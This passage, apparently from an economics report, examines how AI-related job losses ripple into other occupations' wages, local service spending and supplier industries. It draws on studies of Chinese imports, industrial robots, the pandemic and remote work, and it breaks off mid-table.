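The numerator determines whether relative pay rises or falls. Pay falls if σ is larger than ψ, because employers replace workers faster than cheaper output brings in new customers, and it rises if ψ is larger. The size of the change depends on the denominator. When κ is high, many workers leave as pay falls, which limits the fall for those who stay.

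Carpena and Galle use illustrative values of σ = 1.95, ψ = 1.34 and κ = 2.9, which make the fraction 0.61 / 3.85, or about 0.16. If AI lowers an occupation's relative cost by 10%, its relative wage falls by about 1.7%, and its employment falls by about 4.7% relative to the other occupation. The table shows the results for other values, holding the drop in cost at 10%.

| Case | Relative wage | Relative employment |
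|---|---|---|
| Values above | −1.7% | −4.7% |
| Workers rarely move (κ close to 1) | −3.2% | −3.2% |
| Workers move easily (κ = 10) | −0.6% | −5.7% |
| Demand is very elastic (ψ = 3) | +2.9% | +8.7% |

When workers move easily, the wage gap nearly disappears, but more people have to change occupations.

The full model divides nine broad occupations into two sets, routine and non-routine. Workers move more easily within a set than between sets, so ripple effects are stronger within a set. Carpena and Galle used US data for 2000–2007 to estimate how easily people move. The elasticity for moves between the two sets was 5.4 for workers under 33 but only 1.4 for those over 46, so an older clerk would find it harder than a younger one to escape a fall in pay for routine work. These estimates are imprecise, especially for the young and middle-aged.

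To represent AI, they started from an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1% faster, and scaled that gain by each occupation's exposure. The resulting productivity gain is about 14% in administrative services and 1.5% among mechanics and transport workers. They chose σ for each occupation partly from data on whether people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude or work through them with it.

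Real wages rise in all nine occupations. The gains are smallest for scientific technicians (3.5%) and administrative services (3.6%), and largest for mechanics and transport workers (4.8%). The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5%. Carpena and Galle conclude that the ripple effects are substantial, because enough people change occupations to keep the wage gains similar. Less exposed workers still gain, but less than they would if nobody moved into their jobs.

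In an extended version with unemployment and variable working hours, total real income rises by 8.7%. About half of the increase comes from higher hourly pay, 30% from a higher employment rate and 20% from longer hours. People who did not finish high school gain the most, because over half of them work in low-skill services or as mechanics and transport workers.

These gains depend partly on the model's assumptions. In the model, AI makes workers more productive in most occupations, and perfect competition passes the savings on to customers, so everyone's pay buys more. Total spending never falls short of what the economy can produce. Even in the extended version, the employment rate rises automatically when pay does. Like most such models, it also leaves out the transition, including the months a former clerk spends looking for work.

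The breadth of the productivity gains matters most. In one of Carpena and Galle's simulations, machines improve in only one occupation, which accounts for a tenth of spending. With the other values as above, real pay in that occupation falls once σ reaches 2. Scientific technicians have a σ of 2.51 in the AI exercise, and they gain only because AI is making so many other things cheaper. The model can also represent technology that takes work away from people altogether, but the AI exercise treats AI only as a more productive machine. This suited GPT-4 in 2023 better than it suits today's AI agents.

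### Where displaced office workers go

The jobs that best match a clerk's skills are often exposed to AI too. A claims clerk might apply for work in billing, order processing or data entry, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects employment to shrink.

Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied Americans in highly exposed occupations between 2018 and 2024. They used BLS projections to classify occupations as growing, stable or declining, and looked at which kind people entered when they changed occupation. Of those who left a declining occupation, 38% entered another declining one and about 28% entered a growing one. They report that these workers were 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one, but this overstates the difference, because 5.2 is a ratio of odds measured against people who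 left stable occupations.

Workers' prospects depended partly on which occupation they entered. Song and colleagues counted a move as upward if median pay in the new occupation was at least 5% higher. For a typical worker with a high school education, the chance of moving up was 30% when both occupations were declining and 43% when the new one was growing. The data include people who chose to leave, so these chances are probably higher than they would be for laid-off workers alone. The pay figures are medians for each occupation and may differ from what these workers earned.

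BLS's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) counts 3.3 million workers who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it, because their workplace closed, there was not enough work or their position was abolished. The count includes these job losses whether or not AI was involved. By January 2026, 66.1% of the workers had found work, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labor force.

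Only about 49% of displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another earned as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. AI may not be the reason, since more displaced workers came from manufacturing than from any other industry.

In the previous survey, BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2024), 67% of people who had lost sales and office jobs were working again, close to the average for all occupations. Only 58% of people whose employer had abolished their position or shift had found work, compared with 70% of those whose workplace had closed or moved. Abolished positions are probably the closest match in the survey to jobs lost to AI.

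Evidence from earlier technologies suggests that displaced workers often move into less skilled jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs researchers followed more than 20,000 Americans through careers going back to the 1980s. People who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay losses were over 3% larger. They tended to end up in more routine jobs that required less analysis, where they would have competed with people who had less education or experience. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that moves into better-paid occupations have become much less likely since 2000, partly because of industrial robots.

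Some workers in exposed jobs are more likely than others to be pushed into worse ones. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could manage a change of job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have high exposure and low capacity to adapt. Retraining may help some of them. A researcher who studied displaced workers in job training, including many clerks and customer service representatives, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people from both more and less exposed occupations had fairly good earnings gains.

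All of this evidence tracks the workers who moved into other occupations. It doesn't show what happened to the pay or job prospects of the workers already there, so estimates of the size of AI's indirect effects still come largely from models.

### Could shortages in care and manual work absorb them?

One objection is that care homes, hospitals and building firms need more workers anyway, so former clerks could fill the gaps without lowering anyone's pay. Some evidence supports this. Employment in health care, social assistance and construction grew in January 2026 (BLS, 2026), and six of the ten occupations that BLS expects to grow fastest are in health care and social assistance, according to Kelly Services (2026), a staffing company.

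A shortage can keep pay from falling, but newcomers may still slow its rise. If care aides' pay would have risen 6% and extra applicants hold the increase to 4%, the aides have lost two percentage points of pay growth. Carpena and Galle's results for manual workers follow this pattern. The objection is stronger where pay never responded to the shortage. If a government program fixes what it pays for home care, an agency may have had empty posts for years at the same wage, and a former clerk can fill one without affecting what the other aides earn.

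Particular occupations can also have shortages when workers aren't scarce overall. Employers had an average of 7.1 million job openings in 2025, 571,000 fewer than the year before, according to BLS (2026), and 7.4 million people were unemployed in January 2026. EPI's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) reports that wages grew by just 3.1% in the year to August and that hiring remained weak, and argues that workers had little power to bid up their pay.

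Office workers may also be unable or unwilling to take the available jobs, which can require a license, physical strength or a move to another town. In August 2025, unemployed sales and office workers had been looking for work for an average of 29.7 weeks, compared with 24.6 weeks for service workers, according to BLS's *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* (2025).

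The effect on other occupations also depends on how quickly the layoffs happen. If a tenth of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers with little capacity to adapt lost their jobs, about 610,000 people would be looking for work, equal to roughly 9% of the average number of openings in 2025. If the layoffs were spread over ten years, employers in care and construction could probably hire many of these workers with little effect on pay. If they all came within a year, far more workers would be competing for the same openings at once.

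## Which jobs depend on the spending of workers whom AI may displace?

Displaced workers have less money to spend. The jobs most at risk as a result are in non-tradable services, such as restaurants, daycare centers and hair salons, because these businesses can't easily replace local customers with distant ones. The number of jobs lost depends on how much income displaced workers lose, how much they cut their spending, and what they cut back on.

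### What exposed workers earn and spend

Workers in exposed jobs tend to earn more than average, though many do not. Kneebone and Holmes (2025), in *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, counted 30.6 million Americans in highly exposed occupations in 2023. About 20% of them, compared with 28% of all workers, lived in households with less than 80% of their area's median income. Half of these lower-income exposed workers did office and administrative work.

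High earners spend a smaller share of their income, but they have much more income to lose. The table uses 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), which divides households into five equal groups by pre-tax income.

| Income group | Average income | Average spending | Spending per dollar of income | Extra spending per extra dollar, compared with the next poorer group |
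|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $18,125 | $37,935 | $2.09 | – |
| Second | $46,080 | $51,405 | $1.12 | $0.48 |
| Middle | $78,584 | $68,983 | $0.88 | $0.54 |
| Fourth | $126,349 | $92,250 | $0.73 | $0.49 |
| Highest fifth | $286,188 | $159,512 | $0.56 | $0.42 |

The last column is a rough guide to the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) when income changes permanently, and it varies much less than the column before it. A family that drops from the highest fifth to the fourth and then spends like its new peers cuts its spending by about $67,000 a year, compared with about $18,000 for a family that drops from the middle fifth to the second. The comparison is crude because the groups also differ in age, family size and taxes.

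In the short run, household spending can depend as much on savings as on income. Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020), in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, used card data to track how people spent their stimulus checks. In April 2020, households in both rich and poor ZIP codes spent substantially more after receiving a check. By January 2021, high-income households had built up savings and spent almost none of the next check, while low-income households still spent a large part of theirs. High earners would probably respond more strongly to a layoff than to a check, because a layoff is a lasting loss rather than a one-time gain.

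Which businesses lose customers depends on the income elasticity of demand, which is below 1 for food as a whole. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* shows that richer households spend more on food but a smaller share of their income. Restaurants take a fairly steady share of household budgets. In 2024, households just above the middle of the income distribution spent $3,567 on food away from home, about 5% of their total spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those with incomes of $200,000 or more spent $8,489, probably also about 5%.

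Spending on education rises faster than income between the top two income fifths. In 2024, the highest fifth spent $4,492 on education, 3.3 times the $1,353 spent by the next-highest fifth, although its income was only about 2.3 times as high. Some of that gap may reflect which families have children in college. Still, private tutors probably depend on high earners more than waiters do.

### What people cut after losing a job

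Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. They used bank records to track spending on nondurables, such as groceries, fuel, restaurant meals and haircuts. This spending fell by 6% when unemployment began and by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, usually after six months, it fell by another 12%, even though households could predict the date.

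Local businesses may therefore lose more sales half a year after a layoff than in the first weeks. When benefits ended, households also cut their spending on necessities, by 16% on groceries, 15% at drugstores and 14% on their share of medical bills. So a large layoff could put nearby supermarket cashiers at risk as well as waiters.

Ganong and Noel estimated the marginal propensity to consume by comparing states with more and less generous unemployment benefits. Each extra dollar of benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents in the first month. The effect on total spending was probably larger. One rough method gave 77 cents, and another gave an upper limit of 83 cents. Households with little savings cut their spending the most, and the median household had only $1,250 in its checking account. A software engineer with a year's pay in the bank could maintain their spending for longer.

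Unemployment benefits and the pay of other household members cushion the loss of a worker's wages. In states with six months of benefits, household income fell by 19% when unemployment began. In Florida, where benefits were lower and lasted four months, it fell by 32%, and spending also fell more. Because states cap weekly benefits, high earners have a smaller share of their pay replaced.

A survey-based study, *Consumption smoothing during the financial crisis*, found a larger drop, with household spending at about 83% of its earlier level by the second month of unemployment. It counted all spending, including durable goods such as cars and furniture, which people can easily put off buying.

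People also stop buying some things because they no longer go to work. An unemployed parent may not need daycare, for instance. Ganong and Noel estimate that the temporary loss of income explains about $127 of the $158 monthly drop in nondurable spending at the start of unemployment, so other causes appear small on average. They could still greatly affect a daycare center whose customers all worked for the same insurer.

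### An illustration with 1,000 displaced workers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 workers in one city.

1. Each worker loses $54,000 a year after tax, for a total of $54 million.
2. With an MPC of 0.5, they spend $27 million less.
3. A third of that cut, $9 million, falls on local services.
4. Local businesses employ one person for every $90,000 of sales, so they cut 100 jobs.

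That is one indirect job loss for every ten direct ones. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value above | Jobs lost at a lower estimate | Jobs lost at a higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost per worker | $54,000 | 10 (if $5,400) | 148 (if $80,000) |
| MPC | 0.5 | 50 (if 0.25) | 160 (if 0.8) |
| Share of the cut that falls on local services | One third | 45 (if 15%) | 150 (if 50%) |
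| Sales per job | $90,000 | 60 (if $150,000) | 150 (if $60,000) |

The loss of income matters most because it has the widest plausible range. A loss of $54,000 means a full year with no pay and no benefits. If all 1,000 workers quickly found jobs that paid 10% less, each would lose $5,400, and local services would lose only 10 jobs.

A more realistic case lies in between. In the latest federal survey of displaced workers, 66% had found work. If the same share of the 1,000 workers have new jobs at 10% less pay and the rest have no income, the average loss is about $21,900 per worker, and local services lose about 41 jobs.

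The one-third share that falls on local services may be too high. Restaurants, entertainment, medical services, personal care and household operations (including childcare and cleaning) made up about 15% of average household spending in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One-third makes sense if people cut these services much faster than other spending, or if the figure also covers local shops. But a shop pays much of each sale to its suppliers, so it needs more than $90,000 of sales to support a job.

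The illustration also leaves out later rounds of spending cuts. If each of the 100 service workers loses $30,000 and has an MPC of 0.8, the same arithmetic gives about nine more lost jobs. But whoever receives the employer's savings will spend some of the money, which could replace some of the lost jobs, though perhaps in other cities.

### When high earners stopped spending in 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a test of what happens to service workers when well-paid customers stop spending. Daily card spending fell by 34% in the richest quarter of ZIP codes and by 23% in the poorest. Chetty and colleagues also compared areas by rent, which is highest in dense, affluent places. In the table, low-wage jobs are those in the bottom quarter of pay before the pandemic.

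| Outcome | Highest-rent areas | Lowest-rent areas |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business revenue, January to mid-April 2020 (ZIP codes) | −61% | −31% |
| Small-business workers who lost their jobs within two weeks (ZIP codes) | 30% | 15% |
| Low-wage employment, January to July 2020 (counties) | −21.7% | −16.8% |
| Low-wage employment, January 2020 to December 2021 (counties) | −23% | −9% |

The link between rent and lost revenue remained about as strong within counties and within industries, so differences in county rules or in the kinds of local business can't explain it. Job postings that required little education also fell more in high-rent counties, while postings that required more education fell about equally everywhere.

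In both kinds of area, the share of workers who lost their jobs was about half the percentage drop in revenue. If that ratio held in the illustration above, local businesses would at first cut about 50 jobs instead of 100. They would probably cut more if sales stayed low, because few small businesses can pay idle staff for long.

Low-wage employment stayed down even after spending recovered. By December 2021, job postings were about 20% above their earlier level in both high-rent and low-rent counties. The 9% drop in low-wage employment in low-rent counties was roughly what wage growth alone would produce, since it moved some jobs out of the low-wage group. The drop was much larger in high-rent counties, and neither infection rates nor unemployment benefits explained much of it. Chetty and colleagues suggest that some workers had adjusted to living on less or had lost skills. If so, a temporary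 loss of customers can have lasting effects on the workers who served them.

The pandemic probably hurt local services more than a wave of layoffs would. High earners cut back because they feared infection, and most kept their pay. In-person goods and services made up less than a third of spending before the pandemic but 57% of the decline. In the Great Recession, when many people lost income, almost all of the decline in consumer spending was in goods, and spending on services barely changed.

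The Great Recession figures are a serious objection to using 2020 as a guide to AI layoffs. If displaced workers mostly put off buying cars and furniture, many of the jobs lost as a result will be in distant factories. But the national figure for services includes rent and medical care, which are hard to cut, so spending on restaurant meals could have fallen more than that figure suggests.

Government support also limited the damage in 2020. By summer, stimulus checks and extra unemployment benefits had helped spending recover even in places where many low-wage workers had lost their jobs. Workers displaced by AI might not get as much help.

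### When office workers stayed home

Remote work provides a second test because it moved well-paid customers away from the businesses that had served them. *The Geography of Remote Work* (Althoff, Eckert and colleagues, 2021) compared neighborhoods within the same city by the share of residents who had worked in information, finance, professional services or company management before the pandemic. People could do about 79% of the jobs in these industries from home.

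Visits to restaurants, bars, hotels and barbers, measured by cellphone locations, fell more in neighborhoods with more of these residents. In April 2020, a ten-percentage-point higher share of these residents was associated with a further 13-point drop in visits. For New York, the estimates imply that visits fell about 38% in a neighborhood with no such residents and at least 80% on the affluent Upper West Side. In January 2021, a ten-point difference in the share was still associated with an 8-point difference in visits.

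Comparing neighborhoods within a city largely removes the effect of city-wide restrictions and outbreaks. The results also held when Althoff and colleagues controlled for county infection rates and when they left out New York and San Francisco.

The effect was weaker when neighborhoods were grouped by where these people worked instead of where they lived. People do much of their spending close to home, so layoffs at an insurer may do more harm to restaurants in the suburbs where its clerks live than to restaurants near its office.

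The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on visits. Althoff and colleagues had no neighborhood data on hours worked, so they compared cities. Workers outside the four industries who lived in denser cities made up about 41% of the US workforce but accounted for almost 60% of the hours lost in the year to January 2021. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because comparing cities can't separate the effect of lost customers from other effects of the pandemic.

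Remote workers keep their pay but can spend it somewhere else. De Fraja, Matheson and colleagues (2025) study this shift in England and Wales in *Remote working and the new geography of local service spending*. A barber in a city center may lose a customer to a barber in a village. Laid-off workers have less to spend anywhere, but they often stay in their neighborhoods and keep buying at least some local services, while some remote workers moved away altogether.

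Together, the two studies suggest that low-wage service workers in dense, affluent areas depend most on office workers' spending. In the densest US cities, jobs that people could do remotely make up about 45% of employment but 65% of pay. Many of these jobs are in fields where AI already does some of the work.

### Why local multipliers are so much larger

Economists have also measured how many local jobs appear when an industry that sells to the rest of the country grows. In 2010, Enrico Moretti estimated that each new manufacturing job in a US city led to 1.59 jobs in non-tradable industries, and each new high-tech job led to 4.9. Most later studies also found larger effects for high-tech jobs than for others, but well below Moretti's figure, according to Grabner, in *In Service of Affluence?*

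Grabner estimated local multipliers for high-income workers in 722 US commuting zones between 1980 and 2018. These workers were in the top tenth by income and worked in industries that sell to distant customers, such as software, law and finance. Grabner predicted each zone's growth in high-income jobs from its existing mix of industries and how fast those industries were adding such jobs in the rest of the country, then used the predicted growth to estimate the multiplier. Using actual growth could mislead, because a new airport or a tax cut might attract software firms and restaurants at the same time.

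Each additional high-income job led to about 6.7 non-tradable jobs. Only 0.67 of them were low-wage service jobs, which Grabner defines as service occupations with typical pay below two-thirds of the national median and typically no college education. The margin of error for the 0.67 estimate runs from almost zero to about 1.3.

For every 100 additional high-income jobs, the estimates show about 45 more jobs in sales, such as cashiers and retail clerks, 22 in childcare and 13 in housekeeping. Food preparation and serving gained about 7, too few to distinguish from zero. Grabner had expected a larger effect, but the small one fits the spending figures, which show that middle-income and high-income households spend about the same share of their total spending at restaurants.

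The illustration of 1,000 displaced workers implies a multiplier of only 0.1, partly because it assumes each worker takes home $54,000, and higher earners have more to spend. At $150,000, the same arithmetic gives 0.28 local jobs per worker. If the worker is also new in town and spends 80% of that income, with a third still going to local services, the figure rises to 0.44.

Household spending alone cannot explain a multiplier of 6.7, however. At $90,000 of annual sales per job, 6.7 jobs need about $600,000 a year, far more than most workers in the top tenth earn. The rest must come from other sources. Growing companies buy from local law firms, builders and cleaning contractors. New residents need schools and hospitals, and each new local worker also spends money. Over a decade, a growing city may also attract people and businesses for reasons that Grabner's method doesn't fully control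 for.

A multiplier for job creation may not apply when jobs are lost. When a company hires someone from another city, local businesses gain a new customer. When AI displaces that person, the household may stay and live on savings, benefits and a partner's pay. The employer may also keep its office and go on buying from local suppliers. These differences make the loss to local businesses smaller than the earlier gain, at least at first. The loss could grow if people run out of savings or move away.

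Grabner's estimates can't answer the question because they depend on the assumption that losing a job has an equal and opposite effect to gaining one. Import competition and industrial robots did eliminate jobs, so studies of them offer a more direct test.

Another reason for caution is that Grabner found a multiplier of about −2.5 for people in the same tradable industries who earned less than the top tenth. If this also held in reverse, an area would gain about 2.5 non-tradable jobs for each such job it lost, which is hard to believe as an effect of spending. Grabner suggests that growth in these jobs may have pushed up housing costs and crowded out local services, or that people who lost factory jobs may have taken service jobs because they had few other options. In the second case, restaurants and shops could employ more people after layoffs even as their customers became poorer.

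Many claims clerks and office assistants belong to this lower-paid group, so applying the 6.7 multiplier to them would mean using an estimate for lawyers and software engineers.

### If more income goes to owners and high earners

Over a longer period, AI could change who has money to spend. If pay falls and profits rise, demand will shift toward the things that owners and well-paid workers buy. Many economic models leave this out because they assume that rich and poor households divide their budgets in the same way. In these models, moving income from clerks to shareholders does not change which services people buy.

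Several studies suggest that what people buy depends on their income and education. Grabner cites work by Mazzolari and Ragusa, who found that when the top tenth's share of income rises, so does demand for services that replace housework. They argue that an hour of cleaning or childcare costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings, which gives that person more reason to hire someone. Leonardi found that educated households spend larger shares of their budgets on services that need either very little skill or a lot, and smaller shares on those in between.

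Comin, Danieli and Mestieri describe a similar process, which they call income-driven polarization. As people get richer, they spend more of their money in industries that employ many high-paid and low-paid workers. Middle-paid jobs then become a smaller part of the economy, even if no machine takes over their tasks.

Suppose $10 million a year moves from clerks' pay to owners' profits, and that clerks would have spent 60% of it while owners spend 40%. Spending from that money falls from $6 million to $4 million. If clerks put 2% of their spending toward cleaning and childcare and owners put 6%, spending on those two services doubles, from $120,000 to $240,000. Cleaners and nannies gain work, but other businesses lose $2.12 million in sales.

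Grabner's results suggest that this effect has been modest. Low-wage service jobs roughly doubled between 1980 and 2018, from 14.5 million to 29.9 million, while high-income jobs in tradable industries grew by only 2.1 million. At 0.67 service jobs for each new high-income job, the new high-income jobs account for about 1.4 million of the 15.5 million service jobs added. Most of the growth must have had other causes, such as an aging population or more women in paid work.

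The new jobs may also be in different places from the old ones. Between 1980 and 2018, high-income jobs in tradable industries grew strongly around Austin, Seattle and San Francisco, while Detroit and several areas in Indiana lost them. If AI profits go to people in a few rich cities, a housekeeper there may gain clients while a cashier in a town full of insurance offices loses hours. The cashier could move, but rents are usually much higher where the new jobs are.

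## How much larger were total losses than direct losses in earlier shocks?

Economists estimated that the total number of US jobs lost to Chinese imports was about three and a half times the number lost directly. Industrial robots also seem to have eliminated many jobs outside the factories that used them. But research on productivity growth across many countries suggests that new jobs elsewhere can make up for the direct losses. The ratio of total to direct losses depends on what firms stop buying and on who receives the money they save.

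### How a cut passes from firm to firm

An employer that cuts staff also buys less from other businesses because it needs fewer software licenses and less office space, cleaning, catering and business travel. Its suppliers then buy less from their own suppliers. Economists call these links between buyers and suppliers input-output linkages.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an insurer replaces 500 clerks with software and spends $10 million less a year on office services, or $20,000 per clerk. For each dollar of sales, office-service firms spend 20 cents at wholesalers on goods such as food and cleaning products, and wholesalers spend 10 cents on office services for their own buildings.

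| Round | Lost sales, office services | Lost sales, wholesalers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The insurer buys less | $10 million | – |
| 2. Office-service firms buy less | – | $2 million |
| 3. Wholesalers buy less | $200,000 | – |
| 4. Office-service firms buy less again | – | $40,000 |
| All rounds | $10.2 million | $2.04 million |

Office-service firms cut about 128 jobs if they employ one person for every $80,000 of sales, and wholesalers cut about 10 if they employ one for every $200,000. The total loss is then about 638 jobs, or 1.28 times the direct loss of 500. Most of the indirect loss comes in the first round.

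When there are hundreds of industries, economists put the cents-per-dollar figures in a matrix A and multiply the first cut by (I − A)⁻¹. This adds up all the rounds of cuts, as the propagation matrix does for displaced workers.

The calculation assumes that suppliers cut jobs in proportion to their sales. A caterer might do that, but a landlord with one empty floor still needs a security guard, and the insurer that leased the floor may have to keep paying rent until the lease ends.

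### Chinese imports

China's share of US manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many jobs the US lost as a result.

The researchers compared 392 manufacturing industries by how much imports from China grew relative to the size of each industry's US market. Imports can also grow because of changes in the US, such as rising demand, so they looked at how fast Chinese sales of the same goods grew in eight other rich countries. Growth common to all these markets probably came from changes in China. They attributed 56% of the increase in import competition to China's growing strength as an exporter and left the rest out of their job counts.

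When Chinese imports grew by an extra 1% of an industry's US market, employment in the industry fell by about 1.3%. The same industries had no unusual job losses in the 1970s and 1980s, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

To measure losses among suppliers, Acemoglu and colleagues gave each industry the average exposure of its customers, weighted by how much each customer bought. Iron-ore mines, for example, sold 83% of their output to manufacturers, and two-thirds of that went to blast furnaces and steel mills, so steelmaking took about 55% of the ore. If import competition in steel rose by 4 percentage points and nothing else changed, the mines' exposure would rise by about 2.2 points, even though nobody was importing ore from China.

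The table shows how many fewer jobs the country would have lost between 1999 and 2011 if Chinese import competition had stayed at its 1999 level.

| Losses included | Manufacturing | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that compete with the imports | 560,000 | – | 560,000 |
| Those industries and their immediate suppliers | 928,000 | 653,000 | 1.58 million |
| All suppliers, including suppliers' suppliers | 985,000 | 994,000 | 1.98 million |

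The last total in the table is 3.5 times the direct loss, and half of it is outside manufacturing. The 985,000 manufacturing jobs in the table are about 17% of the 5.8 million that the sector lost over the period, so imports explain only part of the decline.

The estimated job losses are smaller when the researchers compare only industries within the same broad sector, such as one kind of clothing with another. The direct loss is then 307,000 jobs and the total is 1.27 million, about four times as many.

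The supplier estimate has a wide margin of error, from about a tenth of the central figure to almost twice that figure. By a rough calculation, this would put the ratio anywhere from a little over 1 to about 6. There is good reason to favor the middle of this range. The study's model implies that a customer's exposure should affect an industry in the same way as the industry's own exposure, and imposing that condition made the estimate much more precise while barely changing the job totals.

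Import competition can also affect firms that buy from the industries facing it. A carmaker might gain from cheap foreign tires or suffer when a specialized American supplier closes. Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction.

### Did other local employers hire the displaced workers?

The supplier estimates leave out two opposing effects. Displaced workers may find jobs in other industries, which reduces the total loss, but they may also spend less while out of work, which increases it.

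To look for these effects, the researchers compared 722 commuting zones. Suppose Chinese imports hurt a town's toy and shoe factories. Local builders can now hire former factory workers, but fewer families can afford a new house. Construction employment rises if the hiring effect is stronger and falls if the spending effect is stronger. The comparison shows only the net result, not the size of each effect.

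The net result for other industries was close to zero. The estimates imply that without the growth in Chinese imports after 1999, exposed industries and their closely linked suppliers would have kept 2.35 million more jobs, and all other industries only 18,000 more. The margin of error around that 18,000 is about 1.5 million jobs in either direction, so either effect could have been stronger.

The often-quoted range of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs runs from the industry estimate of 1.98 million to the local estimate of 2.37 million. The industry method counts losses at suppliers in other parts of the country but misses losses from reduced local spending, while the local method does the reverse. The difference between the two estimates is therefore not a measure of local losses.

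Acemoglu and colleagues consider both totals conservative, mainly because neither includes jobs lost to a nationwide fall in spending. But a comparison between areas misses any gains that all areas share, such as cheaper goods, and any new jobs that appear far from the closed factories. The researchers expected these gains to be small, but they can't test that by comparing areas.

Industries that faced the fastest growth in Chinese imports between 1999 and 2007 kept losing jobs quickly from 2007 to 2011, even though they did not, on the whole, face unusually fast import growth in the later years.

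### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer parallel to AI because they replace workers without moving production abroad. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied robots that can weld, paint or assemble without an operator. US employers added about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

Robot data were available by industry but not by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure from the share of its workers in each industry. If 10% of a zone's workers were in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and its other industries added none, its exposure was 2 robots per thousand workers. They based the industry figures on five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, to reduce the chance that problems specific to American industries affected the results.

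One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Before 1990, the zones more exposed to robots had not been doing noticeably worse than the rest.

Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing. In an estimate that separates industries, the employment rate fell by 0.45 percentage points, of which manufacturing accounted for only 0.16. The total loss was about 2.8 times the loss in manufacturing. The rest of the losses were in fields such as construction, retail and personal services, where Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute them to weaker local spending. Men lost jobs mainly in factories, while women's losses were larger outside manufacturing. A score based on what robots can do would have captured the risk to welders but missed the risk to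 hairdressers.

About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs were not looking for work, so a forecast of the unemployment rate would have missed them.

The robot and import studies have different results for local services. In the robot study, jobs outside manufacturing fell by nearly twice as much as factory jobs. In the import study, services that did not supply exposed manufacturers lost almost no jobs on net, and even the largest loss within the margin of error is about two-thirds of the loss in exposed industries.

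The timing may explain some of the difference. A housing boom between 2000 and 2007 gave many former factory workers jobs in construction. The United States also had a growing trade deficit, which let Americans spend more than they produced, and some of that spending went to local services. Without those conditions, the import shock might have hurt restaurants and shops more.

### Why the national loss from robots was smaller

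Adding up the local estimates would give a national loss of about 756,000 jobs, or six per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the actual loss at about 400,000, or 3.3 per robot. Their figure is lower because it includes gains that the local estimates leave out. Residents of zones with few robots gain when other places use them, because they can buy cheaper cars and may own shares in the carmakers.

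The 400,000 figure comes from a model, not directly from the data. The model assumes, among other things, that a robot costs 30% less than a worker for the same task. The result changes little under other reasonable assumptions, but Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with it than with the local estimates.

Some of the lost jobs may have returned. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the local employment loss per robot was about 40% smaller and the wage loss about 40% larger. Employers in the affected areas may have started hiring again because pay there had kept falling.

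### Evidence that other jobs made up for the losses

Looking at whole economies gives a more hopeful picture. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used four decades of data on industries in 18 OECD countries. They considered four ways in which automation in one industry can support employment. For an insurer that automates its claims work, they would be:

- The insurer sells more policies because they are cheaper, and hires for the work that people still do.
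- Businesses that buy insurance have lower costs and can expand, and the insurer's suppliers may also get more orders.
- Employment shifts toward industries that need more workers for each dollar of sales.
- Higher incomes across the economy raise spending on everything else.

Automation reduced employment in some industries, but not overall. It did reduce workers' share of income. An earlier version of the study, *Is automation labor-displacing?* (2018), reports that this effect was absent in the 1970s and grew stronger in later decades, largely because wages responded less to productivity growth.

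This result is hard to compare with the robot study because Autor and Salomons measured total factor productivity, which automation can raise, but so can a better product design or a more efficient warehouse layout. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that growth in computer equipment and in industry output was associated with steady or rising local employment, while robots reduced it. A measure that combines all these changes will probably make automation look better for workers than a count of robots does.

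Both results can also be right, because a country can gain as many jobs as it loses while the towns that lost jobs stay worse off for years. Which comparison is relevant to AI depends on how much of it takes over people's work and how much helps people produce more.

### AI before chatbots

Two studies applied the commuting-zone method to earlier kinds of AI, such as software that makes predictions from data or recognizes speech. Both found weaker employment growth in more exposed areas.

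| | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 |
| Measure of AI | Growth in jobs that call for machine-learning and data-analysis software | Average share of firms using each of five AI technologies |
| Largest losses | Low-skill and production workers | Middle-skill workers, men, and the youngest and oldest workers |
| Better results | Top tenth of earners and workers in science and technology jobs | Science and technology jobs |

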